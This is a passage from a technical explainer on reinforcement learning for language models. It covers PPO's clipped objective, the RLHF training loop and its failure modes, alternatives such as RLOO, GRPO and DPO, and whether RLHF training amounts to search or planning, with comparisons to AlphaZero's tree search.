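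| 1.5 | −2 | −3.0 | −2.4 | −3.0 | Lowers its probability |
| 0.5 | +2 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 | Raises its probability |
| 0.5 | −2 | −1.0 | −1.6 | −1.6 | None |

In the second row, the token was a good choice and is already 1.5 times as probable as before. The objective is 2.4 and would still be 2.4 at a ratio of 1.6, so its gradient is zero. In the third row, the token was a bad choice, but its probability has still gone up, perhaps because an update for another token changed the same weights. The minimum is the unclipped value, −3, so the gradient is not zero and pushes the probability back down. If the objective used only the clipped value, it would stay at −2.4 and provide no gradient to correct the increase.

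Clipping restricts the policy less than the term "trust region" suggests. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as an approximation to TRPO's constraint that removes incentives for pushing the ratio outside the range. A ratio can still leave the range because updates for other tokens change the same weights, and in the second row nothing pulls it back. The limit also applies to each token separately, so if every token in a 100-token response became 1.2 times as probable, no ratio would exceed the limit, but the whole response would become about 80 million times as probable.

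Clipping also restricts rare tokens more tightly in absolute terms. A token with 1% probability loses its gradient once it reaches 1.2%, even if it starts a much better line of reasoning. DAPO, a 2025 training recipe for reasoning models, addresses this by raising the upper limit to 1.28 and leaving the lower limit at 0.8.

In the first update of each round, the current policy and the old policy are the same, so every ratio is 1 and nothing gets clipped. The gradient of $\rho_t \hat{A}_t$ is then $\hat{A}_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$, which is the plain policy gradient with an advantage in place of the reward. PPO differs from this only after the first update.

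Schulman and colleagues tested whether clipping helps on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three runs on each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result on each task got 1. With no clipping or penalty, the average was −0.39, mostly because of a very low score on one task. With a clip range of 0.2, the average was 0.82. The best version that replaced clipping with a KL penalty against the old policy averaged 0.74. This is good evidence that some restriction on policy updates matters when small networks learn to move robots from scratch and reuse each batch many times.

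It is much weaker evidence about language models, which start from a competent policy and often reuse each batch very little. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers often take only one gradient step per batch. Clipping then never happens, and the method is close to REINFORCE with a value network. But practice varies a lot. Tülu 3, an openly documented family of language models, used four PPO iterations per batch for its 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions, but only one for its 405-billion-parameter version, to keep training stable. DAPO takes 16 gradient steps per batch.

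### One round of the loop

RLHF with PPO runs four networks, which may all be the size of a full language model.

| Network | Receives | Returns | Trained in this stage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | The prompt and the response so far | A probability for every possible next token | Yes |
| Reference model | The prompt and the finished response | The probability it would have given each token | No |
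| Reward model | The prompt and the finished response | One score | No |
| Value network | The prompt and the response | A prediction of the remaining reward at each token | Yes |

The program stores the probability of each token when the policy generates it, so the old policy in the probability ratio doesn't require a fifth network. PPO compares the current policy with both the old policy and the reference model. The old policy changes every round, while the reference model usually stays fixed for the whole run.

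A round goes like this:

1. The program draws a batch of prompts from the training set.
2. The policy writes a response to each prompt, one token at a time, until it produces an end-of-text token or reaches a length limit. The program stores the tokens and their log-probabilities. These responses are the rollouts.
3. The reward model reads each finished response and returns its score.
4. The reference model reads the same responses and returns its own log-probability for every token. The program uses these to subtract a KL penalty at each token.
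5. The value network returns its prediction at every position, and the program computes an advantage and a regression target for each token.
6. The program splits the batch into minibatches. For each one, it recomputes the token probabilities with the policy's current weights, forms the ratios, and updates the policy with the clipped objective and the value network with its squared error. The stored probabilities and the advantages don't change during these updates. The program may go through the batch more than once.
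7. The program discards the rollouts, and the updated policy generates the next batch.

Step 4 turns one score into a reward for every token. The reward at token $t$ is

$$r_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} + \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } t \text{ is the last token} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The per-token rewards for a response add up to the reward model's score minus $\beta$ times the log-ratio for the whole response. The average of this sum is the KL-regularised objective from the previous section, so the per-token version has the same optimum.

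Suppose the policy in the three-token example gave the second token twice the probability that the reference model did, and the two models agreed on the other tokens. With $\beta = 0.1$, the second token's reward is $-0.1 \times \log 2$, or about −0.07. With $\lambda = 1$ and the same value predictions, the advantages go from 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 to 0.53, 0.43 and 0.2. The second token's advantage falls because the policy departed from the reference model there, and the first token's falls because it led to that state. The third token's advantage is unchanged. If the policy gives a token a lower probability than the reference model does, the penalty at that token becomes a bonus, but averaged over tokens sampled from the policy, it is never a bonus.

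*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) gives settings for a typical run. The policy and the reference model started from the same 7-billion-parameter supervised model, and the value network started from the reward model. Each round had 128 rollouts, split into minibatches of 32. The learning rate was $5 \times 10^{-7}$ for the policy and about three times that for the value network. The supervised training beforehand used a higher rate, $9.5 \times 10^{-6}$.

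### How runs fail

A PPO run can go badly wrong while its training metrics look healthy. When Zheng and colleagues trained their model with unmodified PPO, the training loss stabilised and the reward kept rising, but neither human judges nor GPT-4 rated the answers as improving. The policy had settled into a few fixed patterns of response, a form of over-optimisation that the team calls pattern collapse.

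The problem did show up in other measurements. The collapsed policy's answers got longer, and its KL divergence from the reference model grew. Its perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its own next tokens, fell. A few responses also began to score far above the rest. The team recommends watching these signs instead of the reward. Monitoring them takes little extra computation because the program already has the probabilities it needs.

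The team then tried most of the standard remedies, largely on a subset of their Chinese data. Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation did not help. Also subtracting the mean and clipping extreme values kept training stable for a while, but the warning signs kept rising, so longer training would probably have collapsed too. An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading probability across more outputs, could work, but changing one of its thresholds by 10% made a run fail.

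The per-token KL penalty worked best. With a coefficient of 0.05, training remained stable for much longer, and answers improved while the policy stayed very close to the reference model. Changing PPO's clip range had little effect on the results and didn't stabilise training as the penalty did. For language models, then, the clipped objective seems to matter less than its place in PPO's definition suggests.

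The evidence about the penalty conflicts, though. Zheng and colleagues note that Anthropic had earlier used a coefficient of only 0.001 and found no significant effect on training. Both results could be right, because the two teams used different models, data and reward models, and a coefficient fifty times smaller should have less effect anyway. Zheng's team also reports mostly training curves, and concedes that it was aiming for stability, which doesn't guarantee better answers.

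When the team skipped supervised fine-tuning and applied PPO directly to the pretrained model, the model's language ability got much worse. Starting the value network from the reward model or from the supervised model led to similar results, even though a reward model has learned only to score finished responses. Training the value network on its own for a while before the policy's first update made the early part of the run steadier. Until the value network's predictions are reasonable, the advantages are mostly noise, so the policy's updates are too.

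The reward model's quality affected PPO in a way that its test accuracy didn't show. Accuracy levelled off after about 200 training steps, at roughly the same level as after a full pass through the data, but PPO runs that started from the 200-step version went poorly.

The team combined the settings that worked into a version called PPO-max and ran it for 10,000 steps without collapse. On English prompts that tested for harmful answers, human judges preferred its output 62% of the time and the supervised model's 5% of the time, and the rest were ties. On ordinary helpfulness prompts the gap was smaller, 44% to 30%. PPO-max did worse than the supervised model on a Chinese knowledge test, but mixing in pretraining text reduced the drop, as it had for InstructGPT.

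Some failures come from details that aren't in the formulas. For example, if a response reaches the length limit before it is finished, the reward model scores a fragment, with unpredictable results. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* recommends using the reward model only on responses that end properly and giving the others a fixed penalty.

Another such choice is how to average over tokens. If the program averages within each response first and then across responses, tokens in short responses get larger updates. In an example from the same book, a four-token and a seven-token response have equal advantages, but each token gets a gradient of 0.25 in the short one and 0.14 in the long one. Each token in a bad answer is therefore penalized less when the answer is long. Averaging over all the tokens in the batch at once removes that difference but gives long responses more influence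 overall.

More recent work has focused on a mismatch between the fast program developers normally use to generate rollouts and the separate one they use to compute gradients. Even with identical weights, the two programs can give slightly different probabilities for the same token, because they do the arithmetic in a different order or with different precision. If developers store the probabilities from the fast program, the ratios are not exactly 1 even before the first update. The errors are tiny for each token but build up over reasoning traces thousands of tokens long.

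To save time, many systems also keep generating rollouts while the policy is being updated, so some rollouts come from older weights than the ones being trained. A common correction multiplies each token's loss by the ratio between the two programs' probabilities, capped so that no single token can dominate. Open Instruct, the open-source code behind Tülu 3, sets the cap at 2.

The mismatch also undermines the argument that baselines are harmless. That argument requires the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ to be zero, which is true only if the tokens are drawn from the same probabilities that the program differentiates. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows that the update otherwise gains an extra term, which depends on the average advantage and pushes the weights the same way whichever token the policy drew. In 2026, Marek and Ryabinin proposed score centering, which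 estimates this term at each token and subtracts it.

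## Does it have to be PPO?

PPO is one of several ways to raise the reward model's score without moving far from the reference model. Replacing it shows which of its parts matter. Some alternatives keep the rollouts and the policy gradient but drop the value network. Direct preference optimization (DPO) also drops the rollouts and the reward model.

### Other responses as the baseline

PPO's value network supplies its baseline, but a program can also get one by sampling several responses to the same prompt and averaging their rewards. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) samples $k$ responses and compares each one with the average of the others:

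$$\hat{A}_i = r_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward model's score for response $i$, minus the KL penalty for the whole response. The baseline leaves out the response's own reward, which keeps the gradient estimate unbiased. Every token in the response gets the same advantage, so in the earlier answer about the Loire, RLOO would penalize "Loire" as much as "Mediterranean". The difference would emerge only over many samples, because "Loire" also appears in good answers.

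Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Back to Basics* that RLHF doesn't need most of PPO's safeguards. Researchers designed PPO for networks that start from random weights, where one large, noisy update can ruin the policy. A fine-tuned language model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step, so its updates should be much less erratic. Using a value network to reduce noise is then not worth the bias it adds.

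This kind of training relies heavily on what the model can already do. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, trained models to produce a particular film quotation and rewarded only exact matches. A 7-billion-parameter model that already produced the quotation about 3.5% of the time made no progress for about 40 steps, then learned to produce it reliably. A 1.7-billion-parameter model that started at about 0.5% never learned it. The experiment didn't compare algorithms.

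To test their argument, Ahmadian and colleagues removed parts of PPO one at a time. Lowering $\lambda$ makes the advantages depend more on the value network's predictions, and each step down from $\lambda = 1$ to $\lambda = 0$ reduced the reward. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and turning it off made no meaningful difference. They then trained models with several methods and used GPT-4 to compare the models' outputs with the original responses in each dataset. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won.

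| Method | Summaries (Pythia) | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Policy gradient with a value network, $\lambda = 1$, no clipping | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE with a moving-average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, 2 samples per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RLOO, 4 samples per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

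The second and third rows differ mainly in whether a value network supplies the baseline, and removing the value network did not make the results worse. RLOO did better still, though it spends more time generating responses.

The dialogue results probably exaggerate PPO's weakness. With Llama, PPO's answers averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with about 60 for RLOO and 104 for DPO, so that run may have gone badly. The 10-point gap on summaries is easier to believe. Ahmadian and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study over-optimisation or check GPT-4's judgments against human judgments.

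### GRPO

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced for training on maths problems, also samples a group of responses to each prompt. It keeps PPO's clipped objective but computes the advantage as

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_k)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_k)}$$

Suppose the policy answers a maths problem four times and only the first answer is right. The last row shows Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

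| | Right answer | Each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 0 |
| RLOO advantage | 1 | −0.33 |
| GRPO advantage | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| Dr. GRPO advantage | 0.75 | −0.25 |

Multiplying the Dr. GRPO advantages by 4/3 gives exactly the RLOO advantages. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows that for any group size $k$, the factor is $k/(k-1)$. The remaining differences between GRPO and RLOO are mostly in clipping and the KL penalty, which GRPO usually adds to the loss as a separate term instead of subtracting it from the reward.

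Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to prompts that the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. In a group of 16, a single right answer has an advantage of 3.87, compared with 1 for each right answer when half the group is right. Without the division, the figures are 0.94 and 0.5. This extra weight is a bias, but it can help, because a rare success on a hard problem may be the most useful example for the policy to learn from. If every answer fails, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

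GRPO also saves memory because it doesn't store the value network or the extra numbers the optimiser keeps for each of that network's weights. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, estimates that this frees close to half of a run's memory.

### DPO

DPO starts from the earlier formula for the optimal policy, $\pi^*$. Solving that formula for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

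The term with $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one response's reward from another's. In the earlier example with $\beta = 1$, the log-ratio is about 1.32 for C and −0.68 for A. The difference is 2, which equals the gap between their rewards.

The Bradley-Terry model needs only this difference. DPO therefore takes the reward model's loss and replaces each score with $\beta$ times the policy's own log-ratio. If $g(y)$ stands for the log-ratio $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, the loss for one comparison is

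$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big)$$

Training is now ordinary classification on a fixed set of comparisons. The program computes the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses under the policy and the reference model, then adjusts the policy to raise the preferred response's probability relative to the rejected one's. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so the loss is 0.69 for every pair. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the policy doubles the preferred response's probability and halves the rejected one's, the loss falls only to 0.63. With a smaller $\beta$, the policy has to move further from the reference model to fit the same preferences.

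*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods using a 13-billion-parameter model and five preference datasets. For each dataset, DPO trained the model directly on the comparisons, while PPO used a reward model trained on the same comparisons. PPO had the higher average score across 11 benchmarks with all five datasets, but the mean difference was only 0.7 points. It scored 2.9 points higher than DPO on coding and 1.3 higher on reasoning, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness.

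PPO also scored 2.3 points higher than DPO on safety, but almost all of that difference came from one dataset, Chatbot Arena, where both methods made the model less safe, DPO more so than PPO. The choice of data mattered more than the choice of algorithm. PPO's average score ranged from 55.9 with the worst dataset to 62.2 with the best.

Both teams used Anthropic's dialogue data. Ivison and colleagues found that PPO and DPO scored almost the same on benchmarks, at 57.9 and 57.8, whereas in the Llama runs of Ahmadian and colleagues, DPO's win rate was 30 points higher than PPO's. Benchmarks and win rates measure different things, but this difference is another reason to suspect that Ahmadian and colleagues' PPO runs were poor.

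### When judging is easier than answering

PPO's advantage over DPO is odd because both learn from the same comparisons. Training a reward model can lose information from the comparisons but can't add any. Sampling from the policy doesn't add human judgements either, because the reward model labels the samples.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that RLHF and DPO have the same solutions in the ideal case where the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions and training finds the exact optimum.

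In practice, online training, which uses fresh samples from a policy, still does better than offline training on a fixed dataset. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* isolates this difference by using the DPO loss for both. In the online version, the policy writes 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranks them, and DPO trains on the best and the worst. The reward model learned from the same human comparisons that offline DPO used. Both versions started from the same model and took the same number of gradient steps. GPT-4o preferred the 1.4-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 49.7% of the time after offline training and 56.1% after online training.

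Swamy and colleagues favour an explanation based on the idea that judging an answer is often simpler than producing one, a difference they call the generation-verification gap. Checking a completed sudoku, for instance, is much easier than solving it. Neural networks also tend to learn simpler functions from fewer examples, even when they are large enough to represent complicated ones. A limited set of comparisons may therefore be enough to train a good judge but not to train a good writer directly.

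Reinforcement learning then finds the best policy for the learned reward model, which limits the policies that training can produce. Let $\Pi$ be the set of all policies the network can represent, and $\mathcal{R}_{\text{sim}}$ the set of simple reward functions. Offline training searches all of $\Pi$, while the two-stage method can only return a policy that is optimal for some function in $\mathcal{R}_{\text{sim}}$. These policies form a smaller set, $\Pi(\mathcal{R}_{\text{sim}})$. Swamy and colleagues prove that if the reinforcement learning step works perfectly, the result is the policy in this smaller set that best fits the comparisons. Offline training could in principle match it by searching only the smaller set, but it is unclear how to impose that restriction without training a reward model first.

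"Search" here means using data to choose among whole policies, not comparing continuations of an unfinished answer. The argument would also apply to a policy that never looks ahead.

The team considers five other explanations. One is that the policy's own samples are valuable in themselves, but it is hard to see how, since the reward model that labels them learned everything from the same comparisons and the same base model. Another is that offline methods are worse at staying close to the reference model, but both versions used the same regulariser, and adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO hadn't closed the gap in earlier work.

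A third possible explanation is that extra samples make the optimisation easier, even if they carry no new information. To test this, the team nearly tripled the number of prompts for online training, but the win rate rose only from 56.1% to 56.6%. Another possible explanation is that reward models benefit more than policies from varied data. To test that, the team collected new comparisons of summaries from a single model, labelled by GPT-4o. Online training after offline training still raised the win rate from 56.8% to 65.2%.

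The last alternative explanation is that reward models generalise better to unfamiliar text. The experiments support this, but it doesn't explain why reward models also did better on held-out comparisons of the familiar kind. Both results make sense if reward models only have to learn a simpler function.

The generation-verification account also makes a prediction, that the advantage of online training should disappear when judging is as hard as answering. The team tested this in two ways:

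- When the task was to write a two-word summary, so that producing an answer was nearly as simple as judging one, the win rate was 21.9% after offline training and 23.2% after a further round of online training.
- When the reward was word overlap with a hidden human summary, a perfect judge would have to know that summary, and could then simply copy it. The overlap score was 0.354 after offline training and 0.352 after the online round.

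These results make the account more credible, but they come from small models summarising Reddit posts. They also compare online with offline training rather than PPO with DPO. Two-word summaries may also leave little room for any method to improve.

Judging may not be simple for every task. For summaries, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of 25 samples about as well as a full-size one. But when Ivison and colleagues replaced a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one trained on the same data, the PPO-trained model's accuracy on grade-school maths rose from 53% to 58%.

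### What developers use now

Early RLHF systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta used PPO with a value network. Developers began to move away from this setup with reasoning training, which usually rewards a correct final answer instead of a human preference. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from January 2025, using GRPO with rule-based rewards for accuracy and format, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). Since then, the open-source community has largely abandoned value networks, according to *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026). Developers say they did so to save memory, simplify their code and avoid unreliable value predictions.

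Many newer methods keep GRPO's group baseline and change how the policy is updated:

- DAPO, from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, drops the KL penalty, as *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026) describes.
- CISPO, from MiniMax, caps the probability ratio but, unlike PPO, still gives every token a gradient. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) sets out the formula.
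- GSPO uses one ratio for the whole response, to match the single reward it receives.

*Ring-Zero* (2026), which describes reasoning training at a trillion parameters, compared these three with GRPO. CISPO improved reward fastest, followed by DAPO and then GRPO, but the faster methods were less stable. GSPO avoided a collapse in output variety but gave the model little incentive to write longer reasoning.

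For preference training, the published record is more mixed. DeepSeek also used GRPO for its general-purpose model DeepSeek-V3, but the review *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) still calls PPO the principal algorithm for RLHF.

None of this shows what closed laboratories use today. OpenAI documented its use of PPO for InstructGPT, but for ChatGPT, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says only that it was "largely known" to use a variant of PPO. Swamy and colleagues describe OpenAI's reasoning model o1 as a product of on-policy reinforcement learning, but that description doesn't specify the exact algorithm or whether it had a value network. The public evidence therefore doesn't establish that the whole field has moved from PPO to GRPO.

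Researchers have also started to bring value networks back. *Le Critique* (2026) improves their predictions by giving them information hidden from the policy, such as a reference solution. *EVPO* (2026) finds that a value network helps when it explains some of the variation in reward and hurts when its predictions are less accurate than a constant prediction.

Wei and colleagues ran more than 1,200 training runs to find out when a value network is worth having, 96 of them with language models. Their explanation rests on the trade-off between noise and bias, since a larger batch averages out only the noise. They approximate how closely an update points in the right direction, on a scale where 1 is perfect, as

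$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}$$

where $B$ is the number of responses in the batch, $\nu$ measures the noise, and $c$ is the best alignment that any batch size could reach. Suppose PPO has $c = 0.8$ and $\nu = 100$, while GRPO has $c = 1$ and $\nu = 1{,}000$. With 100 responses, PPO scores 0.57 and GRPO 0.30. With 10,000, PPO scores 0.80 and GRPO 0.95. The two are equal at 1,500.

The language-model results followed roughly this pattern. On short maths problems, once batches reached 1,024 responses, GRPO outperformed the version of PPO that relied most on its value network and matched the versions that relied on it less. On longer tasks in a computer terminal, GRPO matched PPO only at 2,048 responses, the largest batch tested. A value network may therefore be most useful for training agents, whose rollouts are long and take a lot of compute.

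These experiments don't show that a value network would help with human preferences. Their value networks had access to reference answers, which most preference data lacks, and the terminal results come from one training run per setting.

None of PPO's standard replacements adds a search tree. RLOO and GRPO sample each complete response independently from the prompt, then use the scores to update the weights, not to choose which unfinished response to extend. DPO doesn't sample responses during training. All three remove the value network, which could have guided a tree search by predicting the reward of an unfinished response. However, DPO's log-ratios can be read as similar token-level values.

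## Is the training process itself a search?

Training is a search in one sense. Reinforcement learning researchers have long described methods like PPO as "policy search", because these methods look for a good policy by trial and error. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (Grill et al., 2020), for instance, uses the term for TRPO, the algorithm that PPO simplified. These methods search the space of possible weights, where each point is a complete policy. This differs from searching through possible answers to a question.

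### A local search through weights

PPO's search is local. At each update, the program starts from the current weights, uses a batch of responses to estimate which small change would raise the average reward, and makes that change. It doesn't try several candidate updates and keep the best one, and it doesn't work out where later updates would lead.

Training doesn't look ahead within a response either. The reward model scores each response only after it is finished, and the training program never compares two ways of continuing an unfinished one.

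The search depends on what the policy already writes, so it can get stuck when the policy almost never earns a reward, as happened with the smaller model in the film-quotation experiment. This applies mainly to pass/fail rewards. A reward model gives different scores to almost any two responses, so RLHF nearly always has a signal for updating the policy, but it still learns only from the kinds of responses the policy produces.

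Developers can widen the search without building a tree. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025) adds a bonus to GRPO for responses whose internal representations differ from those of the other responses in the group. The paper tested a 7-billion-parameter model on problems from AIME 2024, a maths competition. With 80 attempts at each problem, the model trained with the bonus solved as many problems at least once as the model trained with ordinary GRPO did with 256.

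### What AlphaZero adds

AlphaZero also improves its weights by gradient steps, so it is a policy search too. But it runs a second search, through possible moves, before every move it plays. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a network that takes a board position and returns two things: a probability for each move, and a value that predicts the result of the game, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. MCTS uses both. It starts from the current position and repeats four steps, 800 times per move during training:

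1. **Select.** The program follows moves down the tree, choosing at each position the move with the best combination of value and exploration bonus.
2. **Expand.** When it reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet, it adds it.
3. **Evaluate.** The network predicts the value of the new position and gives probabilities for the moves available there.
4. **Back up.** The program passes the value back along the path to the current position, updating the average value and visit count of every move on the way.

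In the selection step, the program picks the move $a$ with the highest

$$Q(a) + c\,\pi_\theta(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + n(a)}$$

where $Q(a)$ is the move's average value so far, $\pi_\theta(a)$ is the probability the network gave it, $n(a)$ is the number of times the search has tried it, $N$ is the total for all moves from that position, and $c$ is a constant. The bonus shrinks each time the search tries the move.

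Suppose the network gave move A a probability of 0.7 and move B 0.3. After nine simulations, A has an average value of 0.1 over six visits, and B has 0.5 over three. With $c = 1$, A scores 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 and B scores 0.5 + 0.225 = 0.725, so the next simulation goes through B. If it reaches a position worth 0.1, B's average drops to 0.4. B would still be selected next time, but after a few more poor results the search would return to A.

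After the last simulation, the program converts the visit counts into probabilities. If A ended with 200 visits and B with 600, their probabilities are 0.25 and 0.75, even though the network alone rated A higher. During training, the program samples its move from these probabilities, then searches again from the next position.

When the game is over, the program trains the network on every position in it. Leaving out a small penalty on large weights, the loss is

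$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \hat{\pi}(a) \log \pi_\theta(a)$$

Here $z$ is the result of the game, $v$ is the value the network predicted, and $\hat{\pi}$ is the set of probabilities from the search. The first term improves the value predictions, and the second trains the network to imitate the search. In the example, the second term would raise the network's probability for B from 0.3 towards 0.75. The improved network then guides the next search, which produces better probabilities for the network to imitate. Starting from random weights, AlphaZero learned chess from 44 million games against itself and then played 100 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, without losing any.

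PPO has counterparts for some of these parts, but it puts them together differently.

| | AlphaZero | RLHF with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Before each action in training | 800 simulations from the current position | One pass through the policy and one random draw |
| Alternatives | Branches from a shared position | Other complete responses, each started from the prompt |
| Use of value predictions | To choose which branch to explore next, and to judge it | To compute advantages for a response already written |
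| Policy's training target | The search's probabilities for all the moves | The sampled tokens, weighted by their advantages |

PPO's generalised advantage estimation is a bit like the backup step in MCTS, since it carries information about the reward from later tokens to earlier ones. However, it works along a single response, while MCTS combines and compares the results of several branches. PPO's value network predicts how a response will turn out without trying any other continuation.

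*LEAF* (2026) is a method for training language models that take speech as input. It samples complete responses to a prompt, as GRPO does, groups those that happen to begin with exactly the same words, and estimates the value of each shared opening from the rewards of the responses that contain it. This produces a tree for assigning credit. It isn't a tree search, because LEAF builds the tree after the policy has finished writing, so the tree can't affect which continuations the policy explores.

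### MCTS as policy optimisation

Grill and colleagues found a mathematical connection between the two approaches. They showed that AlphaZero's visit counts approximate the solution to a problem much like the one RLHF solves, which is to find move probabilities $\mu$ that maximise

$$\sum_a \mu(a)\,Q(a) - \lambda_N\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \mu\big)$$

The first term rewards moves with high values, and the second penalizes moving away from the network's own probabilities. The KL divergence runs in the opposite direction from the one in RLHF, so the solution has a different form:

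$$\bar{\pi}(a) = \frac{\lambda_N\, \pi_\theta(a)}{\alpha - Q(a)}$$

where $\alpha$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The coefficient $\lambda_N$ falls as the number of simulations grows, so a longer search relies more on the values it has found and less on the network's first guess.

In the earlier example with two moves, suppose the values stay fixed at 0.1 for A and 0.5 for B. After about 20 simulations, $\lambda_N$ is around 0.2 and the formula gives B a probability of 0.71. After 400 simulations, $\lambda_N$ is around 0.05 and B gets 0.92. RLHF's exponential formula with $\beta = 0.2$ would give B 0.76.

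MCTS and regularised policy optimisation are similar in that, given the same values, they will prefer the same moves to a similar degree, and a policy-gradient update is one step towards solving this kind of optimisation problem. But the result takes the values as given, and AlphaZero gets them from the tree. It learned that B was worth 0.5 by playing it out and evaluating the positions that followed. PPO does nothing comparable for tokens that the policy could have chosen but didn't.

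Grill and colleagues also used their result to improve AlphaZero, by computing the exact solution instead of using visit counts. Their version beat the original and was hurt much less by a small number of simulations. It still builds a search tree to get the values. So the result explains why MCTS is good at improving a policy, but it doesn't imply that every method of improving a policy is a tree search.

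### Policy gradients used for planning

*Policy Gradient Search* (Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues, 2019) comes closer to making policy gradients a form of planning by using them to choose moves during a game. John Schulman, the first author of the PPO paper, was a co-author. The team wanted an alternative to MCTS for problems with so many possible continuations that a search would rarely visit the same position twice, which makes it hard to build useful averages in a tree.

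They tested the method on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. Before each move, the program simulates 800 continuations from the current position. It stops each simulation after a number of moves, uses a value network to evaluate the position it has reached, and then updates the policy with REINFORCE:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, V(s_L) \sum_{i=1}^{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

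$V(s_L)$ is the value of the final position and the $a_i$ are the simulated moves. If a simulation ends well, the moves in it become more probable in later simulations. The program also keeps counts and average values for the first move of each simulation, and uses AlphaZero's selection formula to decide which first move to try next. It has no tree beyond that first move. It updates only the last part of the network to save computation, and resets those weights for the next game.

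In tests with six different networks, policy gradient search was on average about 65 Elo points stronger than a search whose simulation policy stayed fixed, and about 20 points weaker than MCTS. All three kinds of search were much stronger than the networks playing alone. A network trained with policy gradient search also beat MoHex 2.0, then the strongest open-source Hex program, by 375 games to 273 on a small board.

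So a program can plan with policy gradients, and a system without a search tree may still be planning. But the planning here comes from when and where the program applies the updates. It simulates possible futures of the current position and uses the results to choose the next move. RLHF makes its updates in advance, on thousands of prompts, and the weights normally stay fixed once the model is in use.

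An equivalent for a chatbot would sample many replies to a user's question, score them with the reward model, and fine-tune the policy on those scores before answering. A developer could build this, but the standard method doesn't include it. Anthony and colleagues suggested PPO as a possible improvement on REINFORCE but didn't use it.

### Is RLHF model-based?

RLHF as it stands can also arguably be called planning. Sutton and Barto define planning broadly as any use of a model of the environment to improve a policy. PPO improves the policy using the reward model and the rule that each new token is appended to the text, which together model the environment.

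The reward model is the more important part of this argument because it replaces a human judgement with a prediction. Adding a token to the text is the same event in training as in use, so the program doesn't need to simulate it. Learning a reward model makes RLHF resemble Dyna, an older method that learns a model of its environment from experience and then trains a policy on simulated experience.

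Although the environment's transition rule is known, PPO's gradient doesn't use it. A planner could use the rule to return to an earlier point in a response and try a different token, as MCTS does with moves, but standard PPO doesn't do this. It seems fair to describe RLHF as a model-free algorithm that trains against a learned model of human judgement. Whether this counts as "planning" depends on whether the word refers to the whole process or to the algorithm that updates the policy.

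*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, classifies nearly all reinforcement learning on language models as model-free, because PPO and GRPO update the policy directly from sampled responses. It also raises the possibility that a pretrained network counts as a model of how language behaves, since it has learned to predict text. Most fine-tuning would then be model-based.

This idea is less convincing for a single reply. The pretrained network's predictions become the policy's own action probabilities, and each action appends a token to the text, so its effect is known without prediction. The idea makes more sense for a conversation, where the network could predict what a user would say next. But the training program would have to use those predictions to compare possible replies, and standard PPO doesn't.

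### Adding a tree to language-model training

Researchers have begun to use tree search to train language models. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* notes that search already works well for answering questions and for producing training data in advance, but describes its use inside reinforcement learning as largely open. Tree search is attractive mainly because it lets a program take more samples at the parts of a response where another attempt is most useful, instead of starting again from the prompt each time.

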